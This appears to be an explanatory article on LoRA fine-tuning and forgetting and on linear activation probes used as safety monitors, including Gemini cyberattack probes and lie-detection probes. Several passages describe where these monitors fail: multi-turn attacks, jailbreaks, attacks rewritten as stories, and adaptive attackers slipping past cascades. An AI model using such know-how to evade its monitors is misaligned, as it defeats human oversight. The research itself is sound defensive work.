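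On eight common-sense tests, LoFT at rank 16 averaged 80.5 per cent with Llama 2, compared with 68.7 for LoRA. With Llama 3, the averages were 85.6 and 85.0. The large gap on Llama 2 is probably due to poor settings for LoRA, which had scored 73.6 on the original Llama. LoFT was also one of the nine variants that Lee and colleagues found to be about level with plain LoRA after tuning. Tastan and colleagues compared LoFT directly with full fine-tuning on image classification, where all three methods scored about the same. LoFT averaged 76.1 per cent, full fine-tuning 75.9 and LoRA 75.5.

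### New directions in the weights

Equal scores don't show that the two methods have made the same change. One way to compare the changes is *singular value decomposition* (SVD), which writes a matrix as a sum of simple parts:

M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part takes the component of the input along the input direction vᵢ, multiplies it by the singular value σᵢ and outputs the result along the output direction uᵢ. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions. The parts with the largest singular values have the strongest effect.

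The 2×2 matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) has singular values 3 and 1, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Adding a rank-1 matrix whose entries are all 5 gives the rows (8, 5) and (5, 6). The largest singular value is then 12.1, and its direction is (0.77, 0.63), which lies between the two old directions. In two dimensions a new direction is always fairly close to an old one, but in 4,096 dimensions it can be an equal mixture of all the old directions, with a cosine similarity of only 1/64 to each.

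In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) call such a direction an *intruder dimension*, meaning a singular vector of the tuned matrix whose cosine similarity with every singular vector of the original matrix is below a chosen threshold. They looked for intruders among the ten strongest directions of each matrix, using RoBERTa base and the Llama 2 models that Biderman and colleagues had released. The Llama 2 models tuned with LoRA had intruders at ranks up to 256. Full fine-tuning almost never produced any, and neither did a rank-2,048 adapter trained on mathematics. Full fine-tuning mostly made small adjustments to directions that were already strong.

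Biderman and colleagues found that the weight change from full fine-tuning had a rank 10 to 100 times that of typical LoRA adapters. This change can have a high rank and still leave the strongest directions of the original weights in place because it consists of many weak parts.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, used the singular values of the original matrix to calculate how strong an added direction must be to become an intruder. A change with a total size (Frobenius norm) of 10 has a strength of 10/√16 = 2.5 in each direction if it is spread evenly over 16 directions, but 10/√400 = 0.5 if it is spread evenly over 400. If the threshold is 2, only the change spread over 16 directions creates intruders. The calculation predicted the real threshold to within a factor of two in 82 per cent of their tests.

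In the models they fully fine-tuned, the change was spread over roughly 345 to 385 directions, and the strongest relevant direction was typically below 1 per cent of the threshold. Spreading cannot explain all of this margin, because dividing one direction evenly into 385 weakens each by a factor of only about 20. The total change may also have been smaller, or it may have followed the original matrix's strong directions, which Xie and Alanwar found does not create intruders. How often intruders appear also depends heavily on the original model. With rank-256 adapters and the same training recipe, they appeared in none of the matrices in an OLMo 2 model, 8 to 17 per cent in Qwen and Llama models, and 91 per cent in a Mistral model.

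### Forgetting

Biderman and colleagues measured forgetting by the average score on three tests of common sense and science. After training on 20 billion tokens of code, the fully fine-tuned model scored 54.5 per cent and the rank-256 LoRA model scored 61.7. After training on the coding questions, full fine-tuning scored 41.4 and rank-64 LoRA scored 50.9. In the mathematics runs, rank-256 LoRA forgot almost as much as full fine-tuning.

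Learning less, and so changing the model less, can't fully explain why LoRA forgets less. At rank 256, LoRA equalled full fine-tuning on the coding questions and still forgot less. Shuttleworth and colleagues also found less forgetting with LoRA when RoBERTa models had nearly identical accuracy on their new tasks. For mathematics questions, however, Biderman and colleagues found that full fine-tuning offered a slightly better balance between learning and forgetting.

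These findings don't conflict with those of Thinking Machines Lab. The lab measured performance on the kind of task the model was trained for, and did not report effects on unrelated abilities or examine the structure of the weight changes. An adapter can match full fine-tuning on the new task and still differ from it in both respects.

Shuttleworth and colleagues tested whether intruders cause forgetting by weakening the strongest one in each matrix after training. Multiplying its singular value by λ changes the matrix to

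W₀ + ΔW + (λ − 1)σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ

where ΔW is the scaled adapter. For a RoBERTa model trained to recognise duplicate questions, λ = 0.7 left accuracy unchanged and removed a third of the forgetting, measured as the rise in loss on the original training data. Weakening an original direction of similar strength increased forgetting, so the benefit did not come from merely shrinking the weights. The correction isn't always free. For a rank-16 Llama 2 model trained on mathematics, λ = 0.3 removed 46.5 per cent of the forgetting but lowered accuracy by 15 per cent.

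Intruder dimensions explain much of the forgetting within LoRA, but counting them doesn't show whether LoRA or full fine-tuning forgets more. Full fine-tuning produced almost none and usually caused more forgetting, so it must also damage old abilities in some other way.

LoRA's advantage can disappear at a high learning rate. In one series of RoBERTa runs, higher rates produced more intruders and more forgetting, until LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning at similar accuracy on the new task. When Xie and Alanwar trained a Mistral adapter on mathematics, the model's score on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, fell from 62.6 to 53.4 per cent. With half the learning rate, it fell only to 59.0. Halving the rate also raised the GSM8K score from 64.6 to 68.8 and reduced the share of matrices with intruders from 91 to 27 per cent. The same change made little difference to a Qwen model, which had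 forgotten very little at the original rate.

Training on several tasks in a row can also reverse LoRA's advantage. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next. LoRA lost its earlier skills faster than full fine-tuning, especially at low ranks, as each task added more intruder dimensions. Keeping a separate adapter for each task avoids this buildup. When one adapter has to preserve old abilities, a penalty during training can help. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) penalised changes to the adapter that would move the model away from its earlier knowledge, and kept about 4 percentage points more accuracy on old tasks than plain LoRA. Stronger penalties reduced forgetting further but made the model learn the new task more slowly or less well.

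## How a linear probe is trained and used

Unlike an adapter, a linear probe can't make a model forget anything, because it only reads activations. To predict a yes-or-no property from an activation h, it computes

p = σ(wᵀh + b)

Training sets the vector w, which has as many entries as the activation h, and the number b. The score z = wᵀh + b is a weighted sum of the entries of h plus a constant. The logistic function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the score into a probability, which is 0.5 when the score is zero.

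Alain and Bengio proposed the method for image classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They wrote the formula for any number of classes as softmax(Wh + b), where W has one row per class. With two classes, this reduces to the formula above, where w is the difference between the two rows of W. They compared probes to thermometers that measure the temperature in many places at once.

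### One score by hand

Suppose activations have only two entries, and training has reached w = (2, −1) and b = −1. For h = (1.5, 0.5),

z = 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 0.5 − 1 = 1.5

p = σ(1.5) = 0.82

If the correct label is "yes", the loss is −ln 0.82 = 0.20. The gradient is (p − 1)h = (−0.27, −0.09) for w and p − 1 = −0.18 for b. One step of plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 changes w to (2.03, −0.99) and b to −0.98, which raises p to 0.83. Alain and Bengio point out that this training problem is convex, so the probe cannot get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum.

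With the original w and b, the activation (2.5, 2.5) also scores 1.5. It differs from (1.5, 0.5) by (1, 2), which is perpendicular to w, and moving an activation perpendicular to w does not change its score.

### Fitting and testing a probe

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Collect inputs and label each one for the property, such as "harmful request" or "harmless request".
2. Run the frozen model on every input and store the activations at one layer.
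3. Fit w and b to the stored activations and labels.
4. Choose a threshold on separate labelled data. The probe flags inputs that score above it.
5. Test the probe on inputs from a different source.

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on the 450 prompts of XSTest, which uses the same alarming words in safe and unsafe requests ("How can I kill a Python process?" is safe). Tsatsos averaged each prompt's activations over its last eight tokens and rescaled every entry to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The activations had 3,584 to 5,120 entries, so each probe had more parameters than training examples. Such a probe can usually fit any labelling of its training data, even a random one. Tsatsos therefore penalised large weights and tested each probe on kinds of prompt left out of its training.

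A probe's accuracy depends heavily on which layer it reads. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, Alain and Bengio's probes had an error of 94 per cent near the input and 31 per cent near the output. Later layers can't contain more information about the image than earlier ones, but they arrange it so that a linear classifier can separate the classes more easily. In language models the best layer is often in the middle. Tsatsos tried every layer and chose one using only the training prompts, since choosing the layer with the best test score would overstate the probe's accuracy.

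The *area under the curve* (AUC) measures how well a probe's scores separate two classes, independent of any threshold. It is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A probe used to filter requests also needs a threshold. Lowering it catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones.

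A probe's lead over other classifiers can shrink when it is tested on data from a source it wasn't trained on. Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety From Within*, trained a probe on a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights to detect unsafe behaviour in records of AI agents using tools. They measured macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and averages the result over the safe and unsafe classes. On new records from the six benchmarks used in training, the probe scored 80.7 and the best open safety classifier scored 62.3. When they left out one benchmark at a time from training and tested on it, the probe scored 62.6 and the classifier 61.1. Almost all of the probe's lead therefore depended on training data from the same benchmarks.

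### From many tokens to one decision

A text of n tokens has n activations at each layer, from which a probe computes n scores z₁, …, zₙ. The probe can use only the score of the last token, whose activation may reflect everything before it, or combine ("pool") the scores of all tokens.

Suppose each harmless token scores −1, one suspicious token at the end of the text scores 12, and the probe flags texts with a pooled score above 0. The table compares five ways of pooling for a 10-token text and a 1,000-token text. Attention pooling uses a trained vector q to compute an attention score sₜ = qᵀhₜ for each token. In this example, sₜ is 4 for the suspicious token and 0 for the others.

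| Pooling | Calculation | 10 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (z₁ + … + zₙ) / n | 0.30 | −0.99 |
| Moving average | Largest eₜ, where eₜ = 0.5zₜ + 0.5eₜ₋₁ and e₀ = 0 | 5.50 | 5.50 |
| Attention | Σₜ aₜzₜ, where aₜ = exp(sₜ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ) | 10.16 | −0.33 |
| Maximum | Largest zₜ | 12.00 | 12.00 |
| Rolling attention | Largest attention-weighted mean of any 10 tokens in a row | 10.16 | 10.16 |

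The mean flags the short text but misses the same token in the long text, where 999 harmless scores outweigh it. Attention has the same weakness, but it appears at greater lengths. The suspicious token gets 86 per cent of the attention among 10 tokens but 5 per cent among 1,000. The other three methods give the same result at both lengths because distant tokens have little or no effect on them.

Taking the maximum has the opposite weakness, since every extra token is another chance of a false alarm. If each harmless token had an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of scoring above the threshold, the probe would wrongly flag 1 per cent of texts with 1,000 tokens and nearly all texts with 900,000.

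Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, tested the moving average at Anthropic on requests for information about biological weapons. They trained the probe on mean activations and used the moving average only at test time, after converting each token's score to a probability. With plain averaging, the probe did worse than a separate classifier that cost 0.6 per cent as much to run as the main model. With the moving average, its performance fell between those of classifiers that cost 2 and 9 per cent as much.

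### Probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read activations from the middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Harmful requests are hard to distinguish from harmless ones, such as a request to explain how a past breach worked, because attackers and defenders ask similar questions.

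The training set had 3,175 examples, among them 1,928 short attack prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns of conversation. No prompt appeared in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. The test set also contained three kinds of input that were absent from both of the others:

- long inputs, in which a request comes with whole code repositories, averaging over 900,000 tokens for the harmless ones
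- jailbreaks, which apply known tricks for getting past safeguards to attack prompts
- attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories.

The researchers trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points and kept the probe with the lowest validation error. They chose the threshold the same way, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because real attacks are rare. The table gives test results in per cent. The last row is for Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to classify each input.

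| Classifier | False alarms, long inputs | Missed, long attacks | Missed, several turns | Missed, jailbreaks | Missed, stories | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 0.5 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 70.5 | 47.6 | 6.18 |
| Linear, moving average | 13.6 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 3.0 | 14.2 | 8.63 |
| Attention | 0.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 2.4 | 43.4 | 3.53 |
| Maximum | 7.8 | 0.4 | 30.5 | 5.2 | 44.8 | 5.35 |
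| Rolling attention | 1.2 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 2.4 | 42.5 | 2.64 |
| Attention, trained on long inputs | 1.2 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 3.3 | 35.5 | 2.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 8.7 | 20.7 | 2.04 |

The linear probe with mean pooling missed nearly every long attack, as expected from averaging over so many tokens. The moving average caught almost all of them but flagged 13.6 per cent of harmless long inputs and 75 per cent of harmless conversations about security. Attention pooling also failed on long attacks. Rolling attention, the design Kramár and colleagues selected, missed 3 per cent of long attacks and raised few false alarms, although its training data contained no long inputs.

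Training an attention probe directly on long inputs worked slightly better but cost 22 times as much, because the activations don't fit in the training hardware's memory. Google's AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, tried about 2,500 probe designs. The best ones also took a maximum over tokens, and the final design had a weighted error of 2.53 per cent, about the same as rolling attention.

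The comparison is somewhat unfair to linear probes because the researchers had tuned their training setup for the other, larger probes in the table, which first pass each activation through a small neural network. On 12 public datasets, their linear probe had a median AUC of 0.81, while ordinary logistic regression, which fits the same kind of formula, reached 0.94. A better-trained linear probe might have had a lower error, but mean pooling would still have diluted a short attack in a long input.

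### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

A probe adds almost no computation, because the model computes the activations anyway. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes use less than one ten-thousandth of the compute needed to classify every input with a language model. A *cascade* combines a probe with a language model using two thresholds, t₀ and t₁. It accepts inputs that the probe scores below t₀, flags those above t₁, and sends only those in between to the language model. With thresholds of −3 and 4, it would accept an input that scores −5, flag one that scores 6, and send one that scores 1 to the language model.

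If the probe uses c₁ compute per input, the language model uses c₂, and a share f of inputs is sent on, the average compute per input is c₁ + f c₂. Cunningham and colleagues use an illustrative figure for a probe of 0.1 per cent of the main model's compute. If the second classifier uses as much compute as the main model and receives 5 per cent of inputs, the total is 0.1 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.1 per cent. In their tests, a cascade that started with a moving-average probe cut compute more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy.

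On the Gemini task, the best cascade had a lower error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. A weak classifier such as the probe can improve a strong one if they make different mistakes, because it settles some cases that the strong one would have got wrong. The paper gives the share of inputs sent to the language model as 8 per cent in the main text but about 3 per cent in an appendix. If all inputs cost the same, a fiftieth of the cost would cover at most 2 per cent of them, so the inputs sent on must have been cheaper than average. The error bars are wide and overlap for most settings, so the cost saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

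The selected probe missed 26 per cent of attacks spread over several turns and 42 per cent of those rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed fewer of both, but it still missed a fifth of the stories. Kramár and colleagues say that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a cascade may even help such attackers, because an input that the probe misses never reaches the stronger classifier. The Gemini probes also examined only users' inputs, not the model's answers.

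Companies use probes despite these weaknesses. The Gemini results informed probes that Google has since deployed. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* also have two stages, with a probe screening all traffic. They add about 1 per cent to the computation required, compared with 23.7 per cent for the company's previous classifiers.

### When the model changes

A probe's weights are fitted to one model's activations, but companies often compress or fine-tune a model after deploying it. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on a Gemma model with 2 billion weights and a Qwen model with 7 billion. The probes detected harmful prompts, high-stakes situations, personal information and requests that a model should refuse. Duan then updated the models in up to twelve ways and tested the unchanged probes on the updated versions.

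Quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, did little damage to the probes. Their AUC fell by 0.05 or more in only 1 to 3 per cent of cases, depending on the type of quantization. It fell that much in 43 per cent of cases after LoRA training and 54 per cent after QLoRA. As expected, merging an adapter into the weights made almost no difference. Probes for personal information were the most fragile, with large drops in 57 per cent of cases across all updates, compared with 8 per cent for requests to refuse.

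The models usually still encoded the property, but in a different direction. In a sample of 42 cases, new probes trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98 per cent of the lost performance. Duan also tested a repair that needs no labels. He ran the same prompts through the old and new models and fitted a matrix that maps the new activations to the old ones, so that the old probe could be used on the mapped activations. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, though a case counted as repaired if it regained half the lost AUC or its AUC rose above 0.70.

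Tsatsos tested a larger change by training probes to detect harmful requests on four base models, which had learned only to predict text, and applying the probes unchanged to two successors of each model. One successor was a chat model from the same developer, and the other was a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning it was trained on answers that DeepSeek-R1 wrote. On XSTest, the probes' AUC was 0.88 to 0.93 on the base models and changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on the successors.

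The probes kept working although the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. Suppose the difference between the two averages is (2, 0) and the probe has w = (1, 0), so the average scores are 2 apart. Rotating the difference by 30 degrees gives (1.73, 1), which puts the scores 1.73 apart, or cos 30° = 87 per cent of the original distance. For the distilled models, this calculation predicts that the probes would keep 82 to 86 per cent of the separation available in the new model. They kept 88 to 98 per cent, perhaps because part of the rotation was in directions that don't affect the probes' scores.

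The two studies agree where they overlap, although Duan's results look much worse overall. Duan's probe for requests to refuse also used XSTest and was the most stable of the four. A probe for another property might not have worked as well after distillation.

The probes' thresholds carried over to a new dataset less well than their AUC did. Tsatsos also tested the probes on OR-Bench, a separate set of toxic prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful. At the default threshold of zero, probes on the base models flagged 29 to 42 per cent of these harmless prompts, and probes on the distilled models flagged 38 to 68 per cent. Probes on the base models flagged at most 3 per cent of ordinary instructions. A threshold that caught 90 per cent of unsafe prompts on XSTest caught only 19 to 34 per cent of the toxic prompts on OR-Bench.

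Such problems may not change the AUC, because it depends only on the order of the scores. If harmless prompts score −2 and −1 and harmful ones 1 and 2, adding 1.5 to every score leaves the AUC at 1. But one of the harmless prompts now scores 0.5, so a probe with a threshold of zero would flag it. Anyone who reuses a probe therefore needs to check the threshold on new labelled data, even if the AUC hasn't changed.

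### Moving a probe to an unrelated model

Models trained separately have no reason to use the same directions, and their activations may differ in length. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) prove that two models can still be closely related inside. If they give the same output scores for every input, and their final activations have the same length, then under mild conditions these activations are related by

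h′ = Mh + c

where M is an invertible matrix and c a fixed vector. A probe with weights w′ = (M⁻¹)ᵀw and constant b′ = b − w′ᵀc then gives the same scores on the second model. If M doubles the first entry and c is zero, the probe with w = (2, −1) becomes (1, −1). The activation (1.5, 0.5) becomes (3, 0.5), and its score is still 1.5.

Real models don't have identical outputs, and the theorem covers only the final layer. Lee and Kondor therefore estimated a map between two models by running the same unlabelled texts through both. They matched only the directions that 11 probes could detect. They moved these probes from a Qwen model to a Mistral model, both with 7 billion weights. For the five main properties, the AUC on Mistral ranged from 0.67 for jailbreaks to 0.97 for sentiment.

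Restricting the map to these directions can make it less accurate for probes outside the set used to build it. On Mistral, a probe for privacy violations, which was not in the set, reached an AUC of 0.68, compared with 0.93 when the map covered the whole activation. Lee and Kondor treat the lower score as a useful warning that the set doesn't cover the property. But a user could get that warning by measuring the new probe's overlap with the set from the weights alone, and still use the more accurate map.

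Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, transfer probes between models without fitting a map between their activations. They run a few hundred example texts, called anchors, through each model and describe every new activation by its angles to the anchors' activations. If h = (1, 0) and the anchors' activations are (1, 1) and (0, 1), the angles are 45 and 90 degrees. In a second model whose activations are all rotated by 90 degrees, h is (0, 1) and the anchors' activations are (−1, 1) and (−1, 0), so the angles stay the same. An ordinary probe with w = (1, 0) and b = 0 would score h as 1 in the first model and 0 in the second, while a probe trained on the angles gives the same score in both.

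The method joins the activations of all layers into one long vector before measuring angles, so layers don't have to be matched between models. Tests covered trivia questions, unsafe answers and whether a partly written mathematical solution would turn out correct. Averaged within each type of task, the transferred probes kept 85 to 99 per cent of the AUC above chance that angle-based probes had on their own model. Ordinary probes moved between a Llama and a Mistral model performed at chance, although both models have activations of the same length.

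Transfer can still fail without an obvious sign. On mathematics, probes from other models reached an AUC of only 0.52 on OpenAI's GPT-OSS, while a probe trained on GPT-OSS itself reached about 0.79, so the information was present in its activations but the transferred probes did not detect it. Checking whether a transferred probe works therefore requires labels from the new model, even though the transfer itself does not.

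## What a probe's accuracy shows about the model

A company that uses a probe to filter requests mainly needs its predictions to be accurate. Researchers also use probes to find out how a model works, and for that purpose three claims need to be kept apart:

- The property is *decodable* if a classifier can predict it from the activations.
- The model *represents* the property if the activations track the property itself, and not something else that happens to accompany it in the data.
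- The model *uses* the property if its output depends on this information.

High accuracy on new examples is direct evidence only that the property can be decoded from the activations. Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is 1 for past-tense sentences and −1 for others, and later layers use only the second. A probe with w = (1, 0) predicts tense perfectly, but setting the first entry to zero would leave the model's output unchanged. Now suppose the first entry marks text from novels, and the past-tense sentences in the data are exactly those from novels. The same probe is just as accurate, although the model doesn't represent tense.

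Some philosophers define representation more strictly. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, adopt three conditions from Harding: a pattern of activations must carry information about the property, the model must use the pattern, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. They illustrate the second condition with an uncle who is always wrong about share prices. His nephew can forecast prices accurately by reversing the uncle's advice, but the uncle neither believes these forecasts nor acts on them. Similarly, a probe may turn a model's activations into correct answers that the model itself does not use.

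### Information the model doesn't need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which a particular property was useless for the task. They then probed the networks for that property. In one version, the main verb of every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help a network choose an answer.

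A probe still predicted the tense of other sentences with 82.8 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Accuracy was 82.9 per cent for the same type of network trained on an equal number of ordinary sentence pairs. Much of the information came from word embeddings trained beforehand on other text. When networks trained on the full set of ordinary pairs started from random embeddings instead, the probe's accuracy fell from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent.

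The experiment used small recurrent networks and a probe with a hidden layer, so the exact figures may not apply to linear probes on transformers. It still clearly shows that a property can be decodable even when the model didn't need it for its task.

### Control tasks

A probe may also learn a property from its own training labels rather than find it in the model's activations. If the activations identify each word, a probe can memorise that "cat" is a noun and "the" an article. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed measuring how easily a probe can memorise labels this way.

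"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) pairs part-of-speech tagging, which uses 45 tags, with a *control task* that gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag. "Cat" might get tag 17 and keep it in every sentence. Knowledge of grammar doesn't help with the control task, so the probe has to memorise each word's tag. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

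Hewitt and Liang tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018:

linear probe: 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0

probe with one hidden layer: 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5

The two probes are almost equally good at real tags, but the one with a hidden layer is much better at memorising random ones, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised the probe's selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy on real tags by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the most popular way to constrain probes, did not reliably improve selectivity.

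Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that accuracy is higher on the first layer because each word's identity is easier to read from it.

Selectivity is difficult to interpret because control accuracy depends on the activations as well as on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* reports that a linear probe scored 48.8 per cent on a control task when GPT-2 had its trained weights and 35.8 per cent when it had random weights. If the control task measured only the probe's ability to memorise, the two scores would be equal. Barez and colleagues treat high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode a property, but a difference in selectivity between two models may partly come from how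 clearly each one encodes word identity.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are too simple to resemble language. A lookup table with no trained parameters can solve them by returning each word's tag from the training data, or the most common tag if the word is new. If 3 per cent of the test words are new and the most common tag is right for 15 per cent of them, the table's accuracy is 1 − 0.03 × 0.85, or about 97.5 per cent. Control tasks also work best for properties of single words. Belinkov (2021) writes in *Probing Classifiers*, a survey of the method, that it is less clear how to build one for a property of a whole sentence.

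### How simple a probe should be

Belinkov describes a long disagreement about the right kind of probe. Supporters of linear probes argue that a more complex probe may work out features that the model never uses. Others treat probing as a way to estimate how much information the activations contain about a property. They argue that a weak probe misses some of this information, so the best estimate comes from the most powerful probe available.

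Researchers who favor powerful probes and those who favor linear ones want to measure different things. Hewitt and Liang note that if the activations preserve the whole input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. Its success would then tell us little about what the model had done with the input. A linear probe tests whether the information is easy to extract, which is closer to what most researchers want to know.

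Others take intermediate positions. Voita and Titov proposed counting the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. This count, the *minimum description length*, is higher when a probe is complex or learns slowly, so it combines accuracy and effort in one number. Another group recommended reporting accuracy for probes ranging from simple to complex.

Lee and Kondor derive a limit on probe complexity by arguing that a family of probes should still contain an equivalent of each probe after any invertible linear change of the activations plus a shift. If the family must also be a linear space with a finite number of parameters, it can only consist of all polynomials up to some degree. Linear probes are the degree-one case.

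A linear probe's failure doesn't prove that the information is missing from the activations. Suppose a property holds for the activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but not for (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line separates the two groups, so a linear probe fails. A second-degree probe can also use the product of the two entries, which is positive only when the property holds. On a task that required comparing two tokens, simple second-degree probes improved the AUC by 17 to 20 percentage points.

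### Removing a property

None of these choices tests whether the model uses a property. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested this in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) by removing the property from the activations of BERT, a model trained to fill in hidden words, and observing how its predictions changed.

The removal starts with an ordinary linear probe. For the probe with w = (2, −1), the activation h = (1.5, 0.5) gives wᵀh = 2.5. Subtracting the part of h that lies along w gives

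h − (wᵀh / wᵀw) w = (1.5, 0.5) − 0.5 × (2, −1) = (0.5, 1)

The new activation satisfies wᵀh = 0. Once every activation has been changed this way, the probe gives them all the same score. A second probe may still find the property in another direction, so the researchers trained a new one, removed its directions too, and repeated this until no linear probe could do noticeably better than always choosing the most common label.

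They then passed the changed activations from BERT's last layer to the part of the model that predicts words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The table gives accuracy in per cent for five of the six properties they studied.

| Property removed | Most common label | Probe before removal | Words, original model | Words, property removed | Words, random directions removed |
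|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts of phrases | 59.3 | 85.1 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Named entities | 86.1 | 93.5 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 31.8 | 92.3 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 13.2 | 89.5 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Grammatical dependencies | 11.4 | 76.0 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

A probe could easily detect where phrases start, but removing that information did not harm word prediction. Removing information about the 12 parts of speech reduced word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, far more than removing random directions did. When Elazar and colleagues supplied the correct part of speech again and retrained the final step, accuracy recovered fully, which suggests that the missing part-of-speech information had caused most of the damage. The result for dependencies is much less informative, because the method removed 738 of the 768 directions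 and removing that many at random was almost as harmful.

Word prediction was so accurate because BERT's input included the words it had to predict. When those words were hidden, as in BERT's training, accuracy started at 57.7 per cent. It fell to 56.9 per cent after information about phrase starts was removed, and to 57.5 per cent after random directions were removed instead. BERT may therefore use phrase starts slightly at this stage. It may also have used them in earlier layers, but removing the information after the last layer cannot show this.

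The removal method has been criticised for changing too much. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) found that two newer methods, mean projection and LEACE, remove a property with less incidental damage. Mean projection removes the direction between the class averages instead of training a series of probes.

Other interventions have supported the use of probes. Belinkov cites a study by Giulianelli and colleagues, who used the gradients of a probe for singular and plural to change a language model's activations. The model then did better on sentences designed to test subject-verb agreement. So probes sometimes find information that a model uses, but their accuracy alone doesn't show when they have.

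### Truth probes

Truth is harder to probe for than grammar because many other properties correlate with it. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, argued that a language model needs some record of whether a statement is true to predict what follows. For example, the text after "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to correct the mistake.

"The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying" tests a classifier on 6,084 true and false statements about six topics, such as cities, animals and chemical elements. The classifier is a neural network with three hidden layers, not a linear probe. Trained on a language model's activations for five topics, it classified statements about the sixth with an average accuracy of 71 per cent for one model and 83 per cent for another. Asking the first model directly, with a few worked examples, gave about 54 per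 cent.

Testing on a new topic rules out some shortcuts, but nearly all the statements had the same simple form. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment on a LLaMA model with about 30 billion weights, then added "not" to the statements. One of their probes reached 82.6 per cent accuracy on scientific facts such as "The earth orbits the sun", but only 40.8 per cent on negated versions such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". A probe unaffected by "not" would get about 17 per cent of the negated statements right, so this probe did respond to negation, but it still got most of the negated statements wrong.

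Adding the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to between 53 and 60 per cent, depending on the layer. More varied training data would probably help more, but Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that it could solve the problem, because researchers can only label statements whose truth is clear to them. On such statements, a probe that detects whether a statement is commonly believed or found in textbooks can score as well as one that detects whether it is true.

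Burns and colleagues had tried to avoid labels with *contrast-consistent search*. It trains a probe on pairs made of a statement and its negation, for which the probe gives probabilities p⁺ and p⁻. The loss for a pair is

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term of the loss is small when the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one, and the second is small when one of them is near zero. A probe that gives 0.97 to every plain statement and 0.03 to every negated one has a loss of only 0.0009, whether the statements are true or false. In two of the three layers that Levinstein and Herrmann report, the probes learned almost exactly this and were 50 to 57 per cent accurate, in effect no better than guessing. Burns and colleagues had reported over 80 per cent accuracy on many datasets, so the failure may partly depend on the data. But the logical objection applies whatever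 the data, since the probability that a statement is "true and commonly believed" and the probability that it is not also add up to one.

Marks and Tegmark addressed the problem in *The Geometry of Truth* (2024). *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) describes two parts of their response. Marks and Tegmark tested probes on datasets that differed from the training data. They also added the directions they had found to a few of the model's activations and measured whether this changed the model's judgement of a statement.

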